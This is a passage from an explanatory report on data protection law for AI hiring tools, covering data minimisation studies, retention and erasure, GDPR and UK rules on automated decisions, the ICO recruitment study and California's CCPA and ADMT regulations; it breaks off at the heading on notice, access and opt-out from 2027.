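The researchers tested the idea on film recommendations, giving the system between 1 and 100 of each user's past ratings. With 15 randomly chosen ratings per user, which withheld 79% of the data, the typical error of one standard method rose from 0.915 to 0.963 on a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars, while another's rose only from 0.818 to 0.828. But the system had learned from the complete histories of 70% of the users, and the researchers cut the data only for the rest. The result suggests that a trained system can work with little data about each new person, but it doesn't show that such a system could be trained on so little.

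In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) reduced the training data. One of their datasets covered 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. Their algorithms could delete individual entries, so one customer's record might keep the account balance and another's the job title. A model trained on 18.75% of the entries lost 2% of its accuracy, and one trained on 6.25% lost 5%.

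These figures don't identify which of the bank's data were unnecessary, even if most of them were. The researchers ran one algorithm five times, removing 75% of the entries each time, and no two of the remaining datasets overlapped by more than about a quarter. If several quite different selections work equally well, a regulator can't point to one of them as the necessary data.

The smaller datasets were not always much safer either. With images of handwritten digits, an attacker who held the original records could still match almost all of them after the algorithms had removed about 80% of the entries. Deleting whole records reduced this risk, but deleting whole columns did little because the remaining columns could still identify people. This would be like deleting the address from a CV but leaving the exact dates of every job. When Ganesh and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to favour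 deleting the most distinctive fields, they more than halved the risk for the same loss of accuracy.

A vendor may also want to know when to stop collecting data. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) proposed retraining a model on growing samples, fitting a curve to its errors, and stopping once another record would improve the model by less than a chosen amount. In one test on ratings of local businesses, the method stopped at 42% of the available data, close to the ideal 41%. With a simpler curve that took less account of diminishing returns, it would have stopped at 61%.

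They also tried algorithms that choose the most informative data to collect next. These algorithms collected much more data from a few users than from the rest, and they performed worse when the starting data covered only some of the users. A hiring vendor whose first customers had few minority applicants could see a similar drop in performance.

All these methods depend on how much performance the controller is willing to lose. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) looked for the smallest part of each person's history that preserved a set share of recommendation quality. With one strong model and a target of 98%, the histories could be cut to between 49% and 67% of their original size, depending on the dataset. With a target of 100%, about 98% or more had to be kept. The GDPR doesn't say who chooses the target, although in this experiment lowering it by two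 percentage points made up to half of the data unnecessary.

None of these four studies compared accuracy between ethnic groups, sexes or age groups. Biega and colleagues found that some individuals had large losses even when the average loss was small, but the user characteristics they examined, such as the number of ratings, explained little of the difference for their first method. Losses tended to be larger for users who had received accurate recommendations before, which conflicts with their suggestion that people the system already served badly would suffer most. Leysen and colleagues grouped people by the length of their histories and found that those with short histories could generally spare a smaller share of their data.

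A vendor that watches only the average error rate could stop collecting data while the model was still improving for a minority. If 5% of applicants belong to the minority, as at the insurer, an extra ten percentage points of error for that group raises the overall error rate by only half a point. Shanmugam and colleagues cite work by Tae and Whang that used separate curves to find groups for which a model needed more data. A hiring vendor could do the same, but it would need to know each applicant's group.

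Small groups also face a greater privacy risk. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) tested attacks that try to work out whether a person's record was in a model's training data, and found that members of the smallest groups were the most exposed. Ganesh and colleagues expect minimisation to make this worse, because it tends to remove records that resemble the majority and keep the unusual ones, but they left the problem to future research.

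*SoK*, a 2025 survey of the field by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure usefulness, privacy or fairness when they minimise data. It also notes that some privacy techniques need more training data to reach the same accuracy. For now, a performance curve is useful evidence in a vendor's necessity assessment, particularly if the vendor draws one for each group, but it can't replace the assessment.

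### How long to keep a rejected application

The GDPR sets no retention period for applications. Employers usually base theirs on how long a rejected applicant has to bring a discrimination claim, since they may need the file to defend themselves. The resulting retention periods vary widely between countries.

| Country | Time limit for a discrimination claim | Common practice for rejected applicants |
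|---|---|---|
| France | Five years after the discrimination comes to light | Up to two years after the last contact, if the applicant knows and does not ask for deletion |
| Germany | Two months after the rejection to claim in writing, then three months to sue | Up to six months |
| UK | Three months, which a tribunal can extend; the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six | Six months to a year |

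The French figure comes from the data protection authority, the CNIL, and is mainly meant to let employers contact people about later vacancies. An employer may keep data it needs for a possible lawsuit longer, in an archive with restricted access. German employers that want to keep someone in a pool of candidates beyond the six months normally ask for consent. Even within these periods, the controller must be able to explain why it needs the data for that long.

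The one or two years that the ICO found in its audits are therefore long by British standards. An employer might justify them if it often returns to earlier applicants, but the mere chance that files will become useful is not a valid reason to keep them. Several vendors with databases of potential candidates intended to keep the profiles indefinitely. Another promised in its privacy notice to delete profiles after a year, but restarted the one-year period whenever it added information. Since it kept updating the profiles, it in effect stored most of them permanently. The ICO told it to review its retention periods and how it applied them.

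In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Court of Justice held that data minimisation prevents a social network from using for targeted advertising all the personal data it has gathered, without limit on time or type. The same objection could be made to a permanent database of job seekers.

Short retention periods hinder some bias tests more than others. Suppose the insurer is in Germany and deletes rejected applications after six months. The vendor can still calculate the impact ratio for this year's tool before the deletion date and keep the group totals afterwards. But it can't run next year's version on the old applications to see whether it would have treated the groups differently. It also can't re-examine those applications if a customer later suspects that the tool penalises career breaks.

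Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows longer storage for statistical purposes if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89, which include using data that no longer identify anyone where such data are enough for the purpose. Like the compatibility rule, this may help a vendor that keeps a locked test set only to produce group figures. The set still needs an end date, and the ICO recommends deleting training and test sets once they have served their purpose. Vendors should also check that automatic deletion works and that it reaches copies, such as the forgotten test database in the *Digi* case.

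### Erasure and objection after training

Applicants can also have their data erased before the retention period ends. Article 17 of the GDPR gives them this right if, for example, the data are no longer necessary, the processing is unlawful, or they have successfully objected to the processing under Article 21. The controller must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

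The insurer and the vendor may have to respond differently to a request to delete the same CV. Article 17 lets a controller keep data that it needs for legal claims, so the insurer can keep the CV while a discrimination claim is possible. This exception doesn't let the vendor keep a copy for training. If the accountant objects and the vendor argues that its interests prevail, the accountant can insist under Article 18 that the vendor store the CV without using it, including for training, until the question is settled.

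But the vendor first has to find the record. If it has replaced names with codes and deleted the key, it may be unable to tell which record is the accountant's. Under Article 11, a controller doesn't have to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. If the vendor can show that it can't identify the accountant, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless the accountant supplies information that makes identification possible. A copy of the original CV might be enough.

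Deleting an applicant's CV from the training set doesn't change a model already trained on it. If the model itself contains the applicant's personal data, the vendor may have to retrain it or find another way to remove that data. Otherwise, deleting the CV from the training set is enough.

The CNIL's guidance on AI accepts that retraining can be disproportionate and allows developers to filter a model's output instead. Filtering makes sense for a chatbot that might reveal someone's address, but it is less useful for a CV scorer, which only produces a number. Hiring vendors update their models regularly, so they can often leave out erased records at the next update without much extra cost. A vendor can also train parts of a model on separate portions of the data and then retrain only the part that used a deleted CV.

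Erasure can affect a small test set more than a large training set. Suppose the insurer's tool advanced 5 of 20 minority applicants, and the vendor then erases the record of one of those 5. When the vendor repeats the test, the remaining records show 4 of 19 advanced. The impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.70, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

Article 17 makes an exception to the right to erasure when erasing the data would make a statistical purpose impossible or seriously impair it. The vendor could invoke this exception more convincingly when one of 20 minority applicants asks for erasure than when one of 380 majority applicants does. Members of small groups, who already face the greater privacy risk, would then find it harder to have their data erased. The vendor could avoid this by honouring every request and accepting a less precise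 test.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has replaced the necessity test with outright bans for one part of the labour market. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Union, 2024), covers digital labour platforms, which are companies that organise paid work by individuals at customers' request and use automated systems to monitor those workers or make decisions about them. Food delivery and ride-hailing apps are the best-known examples. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

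Article 7 forbids these platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They may not predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union. They also may not infer characteristics such as ethnicity, migration status, disability, health or sexual orientation, or identify a person by comparing biometric data with a database. These bans apply even if the person consents. Data protection authorities enforce them and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

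The bans apply from the start of recruitment and protect self-employed people as well as employees. A delivery company that screens would-be couriers must therefore comply before it takes anyone on. The directive doesn't apply to an insurer hiring an accountant, even if it uses the same screening software, because the insurer is not a digital labour platform.

For bias testing, the ban on inferring ethnicity matters most. A platform that guesses couriers' ethnicity from their names to compare acceptance rates risks breaking it. The platform could argue that Article 7 does not cover a separate statistical check, because the check neither makes nor supports decisions about anyone. The wording leaves some room for that argument, but asking couriers directly would be safer, because the ban concerns inference. The platform would still need to comply with the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

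Only four of the 27 member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli listed the first three on 1 December, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) mentions Lithuania. About half of the countries without a law on 1 December were debating one.

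The Czech Republic published a draft in the summer and planned to apply its main provisions from 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany was further behind. In early November, Bronowicka and Kocher wrote in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had recently called on the government to present a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged member states to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

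The delay matters because a directive, unlike a regulation such as the GDPR, doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But until Germany passes a law implementing it, an applicant in Berlin can't sue a delivery platform directly under Article 7 of the directive, and has to argue under the GDPR that the platform didn't need the data.

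## What applicants must be told, and the rules on automated decisions

Applicants can object to training or ask for erasure only if they know a vendor holds their data. The GDPR therefore requires controllers to inform people without waiting for a request, and it adds stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone.

### Notices under Articles 13 and 14

Article 13 applies when a controller collects data directly from a person, as the insurer does when the accountant uploads a CV. The insurer must tell the accountant at that moment who it is, why it wants the data, its legal ground for using the data, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights the accountant has. A controller that later wants to use the data for another purpose must say so before it starts. A notice that mentions only filling the vacancy therefore doesn't cover training a model.

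Article 14 applies when the data come from a source other than the applicant, such as a networking site or a data broker. The controller must also name the source, and it must inform the person within a month at most, or by the time it first contacts the person or passes the data on, if that is sooner. A vendor that copies the accountant's profile on Monday and shows it to a recruiter on Tuesday must inform the accountant by Tuesday.

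Article 14 also covers data that a controller generates itself, as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scores. A vendor that guesses applicants' ethnicity from their names for its own bias tests creates new data about them, so it owes them a notice. According to the ICO, candidates in the UK audits often didn't know about such guesses and had no way to see them.

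Article 14 excuses a controller from informing people if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The recitals mention the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as relevant factors. Even then, the controller must protect people's interests in other ways, for example by publishing the information.

One of the audited vendors with a database of potential candidates relied on this exception. It had put a privacy policy on its website but had not contacted anyone. The ICO found that the vendor couldn't justify this, since it held each person's name and email address and hadn't considered its options. Automated emails take little effort to send, even to a million people. A vendor with no contact details would have a better argument, especially if it used the profiles only for group statistics, a purpose that Article 14 mentions in this exception.

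The EU's Article 13 has no such exception for data collected directly from applicants. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added one, but only for reuse in research, archiving or statistics. The UK exception might help a vendor that calculates impact ratios from old applications, but not one that trains a scoring model on them.

Another audit covered a vendor that scored candidates' written answers to interview questions. Its privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's. The contracts didn't make clear who had to inform candidates, so nobody did it properly. The vendor's policy also contained very little about the vendor's own work as a controller, which included anonymising applications for training and guessing characteristics for bias monitoring. The ICO described this processing as effectively "invisible" and a likely breach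 of the GDPR's transparency principle.

Controllers can agree by contract who sends the notice, but each remains responsible for informing people about its own processing. The insurer may not know how the vendor trains its central model, so the vendor has to supply that part of the explanation. The ICO praised some vendors of game-based assessments for publishing explanations of their scoring and training, even though they were only processors. These vendors linked to the explanations when they invited candidates to take the assessment.

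### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Although it uses the word "right", it works as a prohibition, and nobody has to invoke it. The Court of Justice established this in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*. The prohibition applies if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision about a person. The Court interprets this broadly, and recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.
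2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. A recruiter who approves every rejection without looking at the application does not change this.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting the accountant would normally qualify, because it ends their chance of getting the job.

There are three exceptions. The first covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The EU authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist. The insurer in the earlier example received 400 applications, which a recruiter could read. The second exception requires an EU or national law that authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The third is explicit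 consent, which is as doubtful here as it is for training.

An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The person who reviews the decision needs the authority to change it. If the decision uses special category data such as ethnicity or health, the employer also needs suitable safeguards and either the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

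### When the score is the decision

Vendors often argue that their software only produces a score and that the employer decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, similarly argued that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them.

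The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

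So a hiring process can fall under Article 22 even when a person signs the final decision. The insurer's model advanced 119 of 400 applicants. Suppose a recruiter looked at the other 281 and reversed three of the rejections. The model's result would have stood for 99% of them, which resembles the finding about banks. But the Court did not set a percentage, and the reversal rate alone can't show whether Article 22 applies, because the recruiter might have read all 281 applications carefully and agreed with the model on 278.

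Vendors that score people in their own databases and sell the results to recruiters are most like SCHUFA, because they too are controllers. When a vendor scores the accountant on the insurer's instructions, the insurer is normally responsible for both the score and the rejection. The insurer still needs the vendor to explain the score, so its contract should require this.

### The right to an explanation

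In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained its assessment properly. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the dispute became about how much it had to reveal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted it to provide CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

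The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data that let her understand which of her data the agency had used and how. A controller must explain its system even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The insurer could tell the accountant, for example, that two more years of auditing experience would have brought the score above the cut-off. This would help someone contest a rejection or apply again, but it would not show whether the tool gives women lower scores than men with the same experience.

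A controller can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret.

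The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If a recruiter properly considers the accountant's application alongside the score, the accountant can still request the score but may not be entitled to an explanation of the logic behind it. Employers therefore have a reason to describe their tools as decision support.

### Access requests as evidence

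Article 15 also lets people obtain a copy of their data, normally within a month, along with information about what it is used for, who receives it and where it came from. The accountant could learn what score the model gave them, whether anyone had guessed their ethnicity and whether the insurer had passed their CV to a vendor. Journalists, unions and researchers have no such right over other people's data, but applicants can share the replies with them.

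Suppose two accountants with almost identical careers apply for the same job and find that one scored 81 and the other 54. The gap is a good reason to ask the insurer for an explanation, but it does not prove discrimination. The scores may reflect a difference that the applicants hadn't noticed, such as a missing qualification.

Applicants would struggle to calculate an impact ratio this way. In the insurer's case, 15 of the 20 minority applicants were rejected. If all 15 shared their replies, they would have their own scores but wouldn't know that the model had advanced 25% of the minority and 30% of the majority. They would also need data from successful applicants and from the majority group, but people who got an interview are less likely to make requests than people who suspect unfair treatment.

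Replies to access requests can also be wrong, as CK found, and an applicant usually can't verify a score without seeing other people's. A data protection authority can demand all the personal data it needs for an investigation, which can include data from everyone who applied. Access requests are therefore more useful for supporting a complaint to an authority than for measuring bias directly.

### The UK reform

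The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new rules do not apply retroactively. The ICO's *Introduction* to its *Recruitment rewired* study describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
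| Starting point | A ban with three exceptions | Permission, with safeguards |
| Usual basis for an employer | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent | Almost any ground in Article 6, including legitimate interests |
| Special category data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority |
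| Safeguards | At least human intervention and a chance to respond and contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

A British insurer can now rely on legitimate interests to let software reject the accountant, if it passes the balancing test. It must tell the accountant about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An EU insurer would first have to show that one of the three exceptions applied.

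Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so heavy reliance on scores matters in the UK too. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it, since the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU.

The UK kept the prohibition for decisions based even partly on special category data, unless the employer meets one of the conditions in Article 22B. This could affect an ordinary CV scorer, because a CV may mention a trade union post or a long illness. The prohibition also limits how a vendor can correct bias. If the vendor's software used a lower cut-off for an ethnic minority, it would use ethnicity to decide about individuals, and Article 22B would apply. Article 22B would not apply to a separate test that only compares the groups'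 results, because the test involves no decision about an individual. The prohibition does not cover the use of sex or age.

### What employers told the ICO

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO contacted 37 employers in 2025. It met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. It identified possible employers through web searches and case studies on vendors' websites, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. The final selection covered a range of industries, vendors and recruitment stages. Employers described their tools and provided documents, and some gave demonstrations.

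Most of the 37 thought that their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated decisions. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

Whether a rejection was solely automated often depended on how recruiters treated low scores. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software labels candidates green, amber or red. A manager trained to review every score concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. Human involvement has to be meaningful for every candidate, and helping to design the model beforehand does not count.

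When recruiters read only the high-scoring applications, bias is also harder to notice. If a tool wrongly gives low scores to applicants with foreign qualifications, recruiters are least likely to read those applications. Many of the employers had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair, though a few regularly checked the results for bias.

The ICO made an exception for simple screening questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. According to its *Key findings*, software that rejects everyone who answers "no" is enforcing a fixed rule, not making a decision, because it does not evaluate the person. This distinction is debatable, and an EU authority might disagree with it. Article 22 covers automated processing in general, not only profiling, and an applicant who misunderstands the question is rejected just as one with a low score would be.

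UK employers must give people information when collecting their data, when responding to an access request and when making an automated decision. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that many employers thought the general privacy notice was enough for all three. One notice said only that screening "may be automated". Another employer had an online form for contesting decisions, but never directed candidates to the privacy notice that contained the link to it. A third told rejected candidates that they could ask for human intervention, but had no procedure for handling such requests.

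Employers almost always said rejected candidates rarely queried decisions. The ICO couldn't explain why so few did. Candidates may have been satisfied, or may not have known that software had rejected them, so having few complaints is poor evidence that a tool works well.

The ICO also commissioned focus groups with 33 job seekers, reported in Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025). Participants wanted to know when employers used automation, what data it processed and how it reached decisions. They were generally comfortable with CV filtering but warier of online behavioural assessments. The sample is too small to show how common these views are among applicants.

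The ICO deliberately looked for employers that seemed to automate their hiring, so the 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole economy. The study also relied on what employers chose to disclose, so it may have missed some automated decisions, and it did not examine what happened to candidates. The ICO stresses that the study was "not an audit or investigation". It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That survey is larger, but it relies on respondents' own descriptions, and the ICO's study suggests that employers can misjudge whether their software makes the decision.

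### Guidance and enforcement

The ICO published draft guidance on the new UK rules together with the study, and consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). The final version had not appeared by mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Until it is published, employers that automate rejections can work from the legislation and the draft. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Even for partly automated systems that keep a human involved, the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people.

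In the EU, the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as its coordinated enforcement topic for 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. National authorities will examine the issue in parallel that year. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against the ride-hailing company Uber to Article 22.

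## California's rules for applicant and employee data

Employers in California may let software reject applicants without needing an exception like those in Article 22 of the GDPR. From 1 January 2027, however, they must tell applicants about the software before using it, explain the outcome to those who ask and sometimes let them opt out. These duties add to the CCPA's older rules on collecting, reusing and deleting personal information.

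### Which employers the CCPA covers

A company meets the CCPA's thresholds if its annual revenue exceeds $26.625 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Suppose the accountant's insurer operates in California. Insurers follow a separate state law for much of their policyholders' data, but the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) include an example in which an insurance company must follow the CCPA for its employees and job applicants. (CPPA is CalPrivacy's older abbreviation.) A vendor too small to meet any of the thresholds must still accept CCPA terms in its contract with the insurer.

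Applicants can't normally sue an employer that breaks these rules, because the CCPA allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. CalPrivacy can fine the employer up to $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 if it was intentional. If the insurer gave none of its 400 applicants a proper notice, and each counted as one unintentional violation, the maximum fine would be about $1.07 million.

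### Notice and reuse

An employer covered by the CCPA must give an applicant a Notice at Collection by the time it collects their CV. The notice lists the categories of personal information, the purposes, how long the employer will keep each category and whether it sells or shares any of them. A link beside the "submit" button is enough if it leads straight to the part of the privacy policy that contains this information. An employer that gives no notice may not collect the information.

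Vendors that build databases from public profiles have lighter duties in California than in Europe. The CCPA excludes much publicly available information, so it may not cover an open professional profile at all. Even when the CCPA applies, a company that doesn't collect data directly from people doesn't have to give them a Notice at Collection unless it sells or shares the data. A registered data broker can avoid the notice by including in its registration a link to a privacy policy that explains how to opt out.

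Section 1798.100(c) of California's Civil Code requires the insurer's use of the CV to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which the insurer collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it was collected. Regulation 7002 sets out how to apply this test.

The insurer first considers what applicants would reasonably expect. That depends on their relationship with the insurer, the type and amount of information, how the insurer obtained it, how clearly it disclosed the purpose, and whether applicants can see that other companies are involved. For a new purpose, the insurer then considers how closely that purpose is linked to those expectations. Finally, it works out the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to applicants, and the safeguards that would reduce that harm. If the purpose fails the test, the insurer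 needs consent, which applicants can normally withdraw at any time.

In the regulation, using data to repair faults in a service the person requested is an example of a strong link, and using cloud storage data to develop unrelated facial recognition is an example of a weak one. Checking the insurer's own tool for bias is closer to the strong example. Training a scorer for many employers is harder to classify, but the accountant may not know the vendor exists, which counts against the vendor.

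The result resembles the GDPR's compatibility test, but California gives more weight to disclosure. A prominent statement on the application form that the vendor will use CVs to improve its scoring software would help shape what applicants can reasonably expect.

California's test refers to the minimum information necessary and, unlike the GDPR, does not separately require data to be adequate. This makes it harder to argue that a vendor breaks California's rule by testing with too little data. A vendor that tests with many applications can still argue that they are the minimum it needs to detect discrimination.

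### Vendors that improve their products with employers' data

In California, a vendor that handles data for an employer under a suitable contract is a "service provider", roughly equivalent to a processor under the GDPR. The contract must describe the purposes specifically and prohibit the vendor from selling the data. If the contract doesn't meet the requirements, the vendor isn't a service provider, and the employer may in effect be selling its applicants' data. Applicants would then have a right to stop the sale.

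A service provider may use an employer's data internally to build or improve the service it provides to that employer, even if the contract doesn't mention this, but it may not use the data to perform services for anyone else. In one of the regulation's examples, an email marketing company may study how a client's customers respond to messages and offer the resulting improvements to everyone, but it may not use the client's mailing list to send another client's messages.

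By analogy, the vendor could use the accountant's CV to improve its scorer and then rent the improved scorer to other employers. This is more permissive than the ICO's position, which would make the vendor a controller that needs its own legal ground. The vendor could not show the CV to another employer or add the accountant to a database of candidates. The rule probably wouldn't cover a new product that predicts resignations either, because that isn't the service the insurer is using.

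The regulations are less clear about whether a vendor may pool data from different clients. The contract must prohibit the vendor from combining the insurer's data with data from other sources unless the CCPA or its regulations expressly permit it. In another example in the regulations, a delivery company uses addresses from its business clients to identify faulty ones, which suggests that some learning across clients is acceptable. But checking addresses is much simpler than training a model on the careers of 50 employers' applicants, so a cautious vendor would not rely on the example alone.

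This became harder on 1 January 2025, when the CCPA began to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information", as the IAPP's *New laws in California look to the future of privacy and AI* explains. If a chatbot trained on CVs can reproduce the accountant's career history, the vendor arguably takes the accountant's data to every new customer. This is less likely with a scorer that returns only a number. An applicant could also argue that the right to deletion covers such a chatbot, but the regulation on deletion requests doesn't explain how a company would remove one person's data from a trained model.

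### Rights to know, correct, delete and limit

The accountant can ask the insurer for the specific information it holds about them. The insurer must confirm the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or 90 if it explains the delay. The same deadlines apply to requests for correction and deletion.

The right to correction could matter to an applicant whose CV the software has misread, for example if the vendor's system records that the accountant has no degree. The insurer can refuse to change the entry only if, considering all the circumstances, it is more likely than not to be accurate. Without the accountant's agreement, the insurer also can't delete the entry instead of correcting it if that would make it harder for the accountant to get a job.

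The right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the person, so the insurer could argue that the right doesn't cover a score the model produced. The insurer must also tell its service providers to delete their copies. However, it can comply by deidentifying the data or combining them into group totals instead of erasing them. This lets it delete the individual files but keep the number of applicants and rejections in each group, which helps with bias testing.

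People can also limit the use of "sensitive personal information". This includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, union membership, health, sexual orientation, and citizenship and immigration status. As in the GDPR, sex is not included. Age matters only because all personal information about people known to be under 16 counts as sensitive.

This right has several exceptions, and an employer could use some of them for bias testing. A business may use sensitive information to check or improve the quality of a product or service that it owns or controls, if the use is necessary and proportionate. It may also use information about ethnicity to investigate claims of racial discrimination. The insurer could therefore argue that applicants who told it their ethnicity can't withdraw the information from a routine test. The quality exception would be less certain to apply if the insurer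 only rented the tool and had no control over it.

### Risk assessments

The regulations in force since January 2026 require a business to carry out a risk assessment before it starts certain kinds of processing. Several of these are common in hiring:

- using ADMT to make a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone;
- processing sensitive personal information, apart from a few routine employment purposes such as payroll;
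- using software to infer an applicant's ability, reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, which can include video recording;
- processing personal information that the business intends to use to train ADMT for significant decisions.

"Intends to use" includes letting someone else use the data. If the insurer lets its vendor train such a tool on applications, the insurer must assess the risks even if it doesn't use the tool itself. A bias test counts as training only if the vendor adjusts the model in response, but a test that uses applicants' ethnicity needs an assessment either way because ethnicity is sensitive information. That requirement exempts routine payroll work but not checks for discrimination.

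In its risk assessment, the business must state its purpose for processing the data more precisely than "to improve our services". It must also record the minimum information it needs, how long it will keep the information and roughly how many people are affected. It must identify the benefits, the harms to privacy and any safeguards it plans to use. The regulations list unlawful discrimination among the harms a business may consider. A business that uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a decision must also describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. The goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits.

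The vendor often has much of this information. A business that supplies ADMT trained on personal information must give the employer all available facts the employer needs for its own assessment. A service provider must also cooperate and may not misrepresent those facts. The duty covers only facts available to the vendor, so a vendor that has never compared the tool's results for different ethnic groups has no such comparison to provide.

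| Date | What the business must do |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2026 | Assess new processing before starting it |
| 1 January 2027 | Comply with the rules on ADMT notices, access and opt-outs |
| 31 December 2027 | Finish assessments of processing that began before 2026 and still continues |
| 1 April 2028 | Submit information about all assessments from 2026 and 2027 |

After that, a business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The routine submission contains only the number of assessments, the kinds of data involved and an executive's statement that the business carried them out. If CalPrivacy or the attorney general asks for the full reports, the business must supply them within 30 days. The regulator might therefore not learn of a serious weakness in a hiring tool unless it asks for the report.

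### When a human takes a tool outside the ADMT rules

The regulations define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking. A tool substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
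2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

If a recruiter reads each of the 281 applications that the insurer's model rejected, considers the score and can overrule it, the tool isn't ADMT, even if the recruiter agrees with every rejection. At three minutes per application, this review would take about 14 hours. If the recruiter approves the whole list with one click, the tool is ADMT.

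The rules on notice, access and opt-out for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) don't apply to a tool whose output a human reviews. The employer also doesn't need a risk assessment for using ADMT, although it may still need one for another reason. Human review also affects how the rules treat training data, because the same scorer can be ADMT for an employer that automates rejections but not for one that reviews them. A vendor that sells to both should assume that its training data will be used to build ADMT.

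The regulations also don't count advertising as a significant decision. This exclusion applies to software that decides who sees the insurer's job advertisement, even though people who never see the advertisement are unlikely to apply.

### Notice, access and opt-out from 2027

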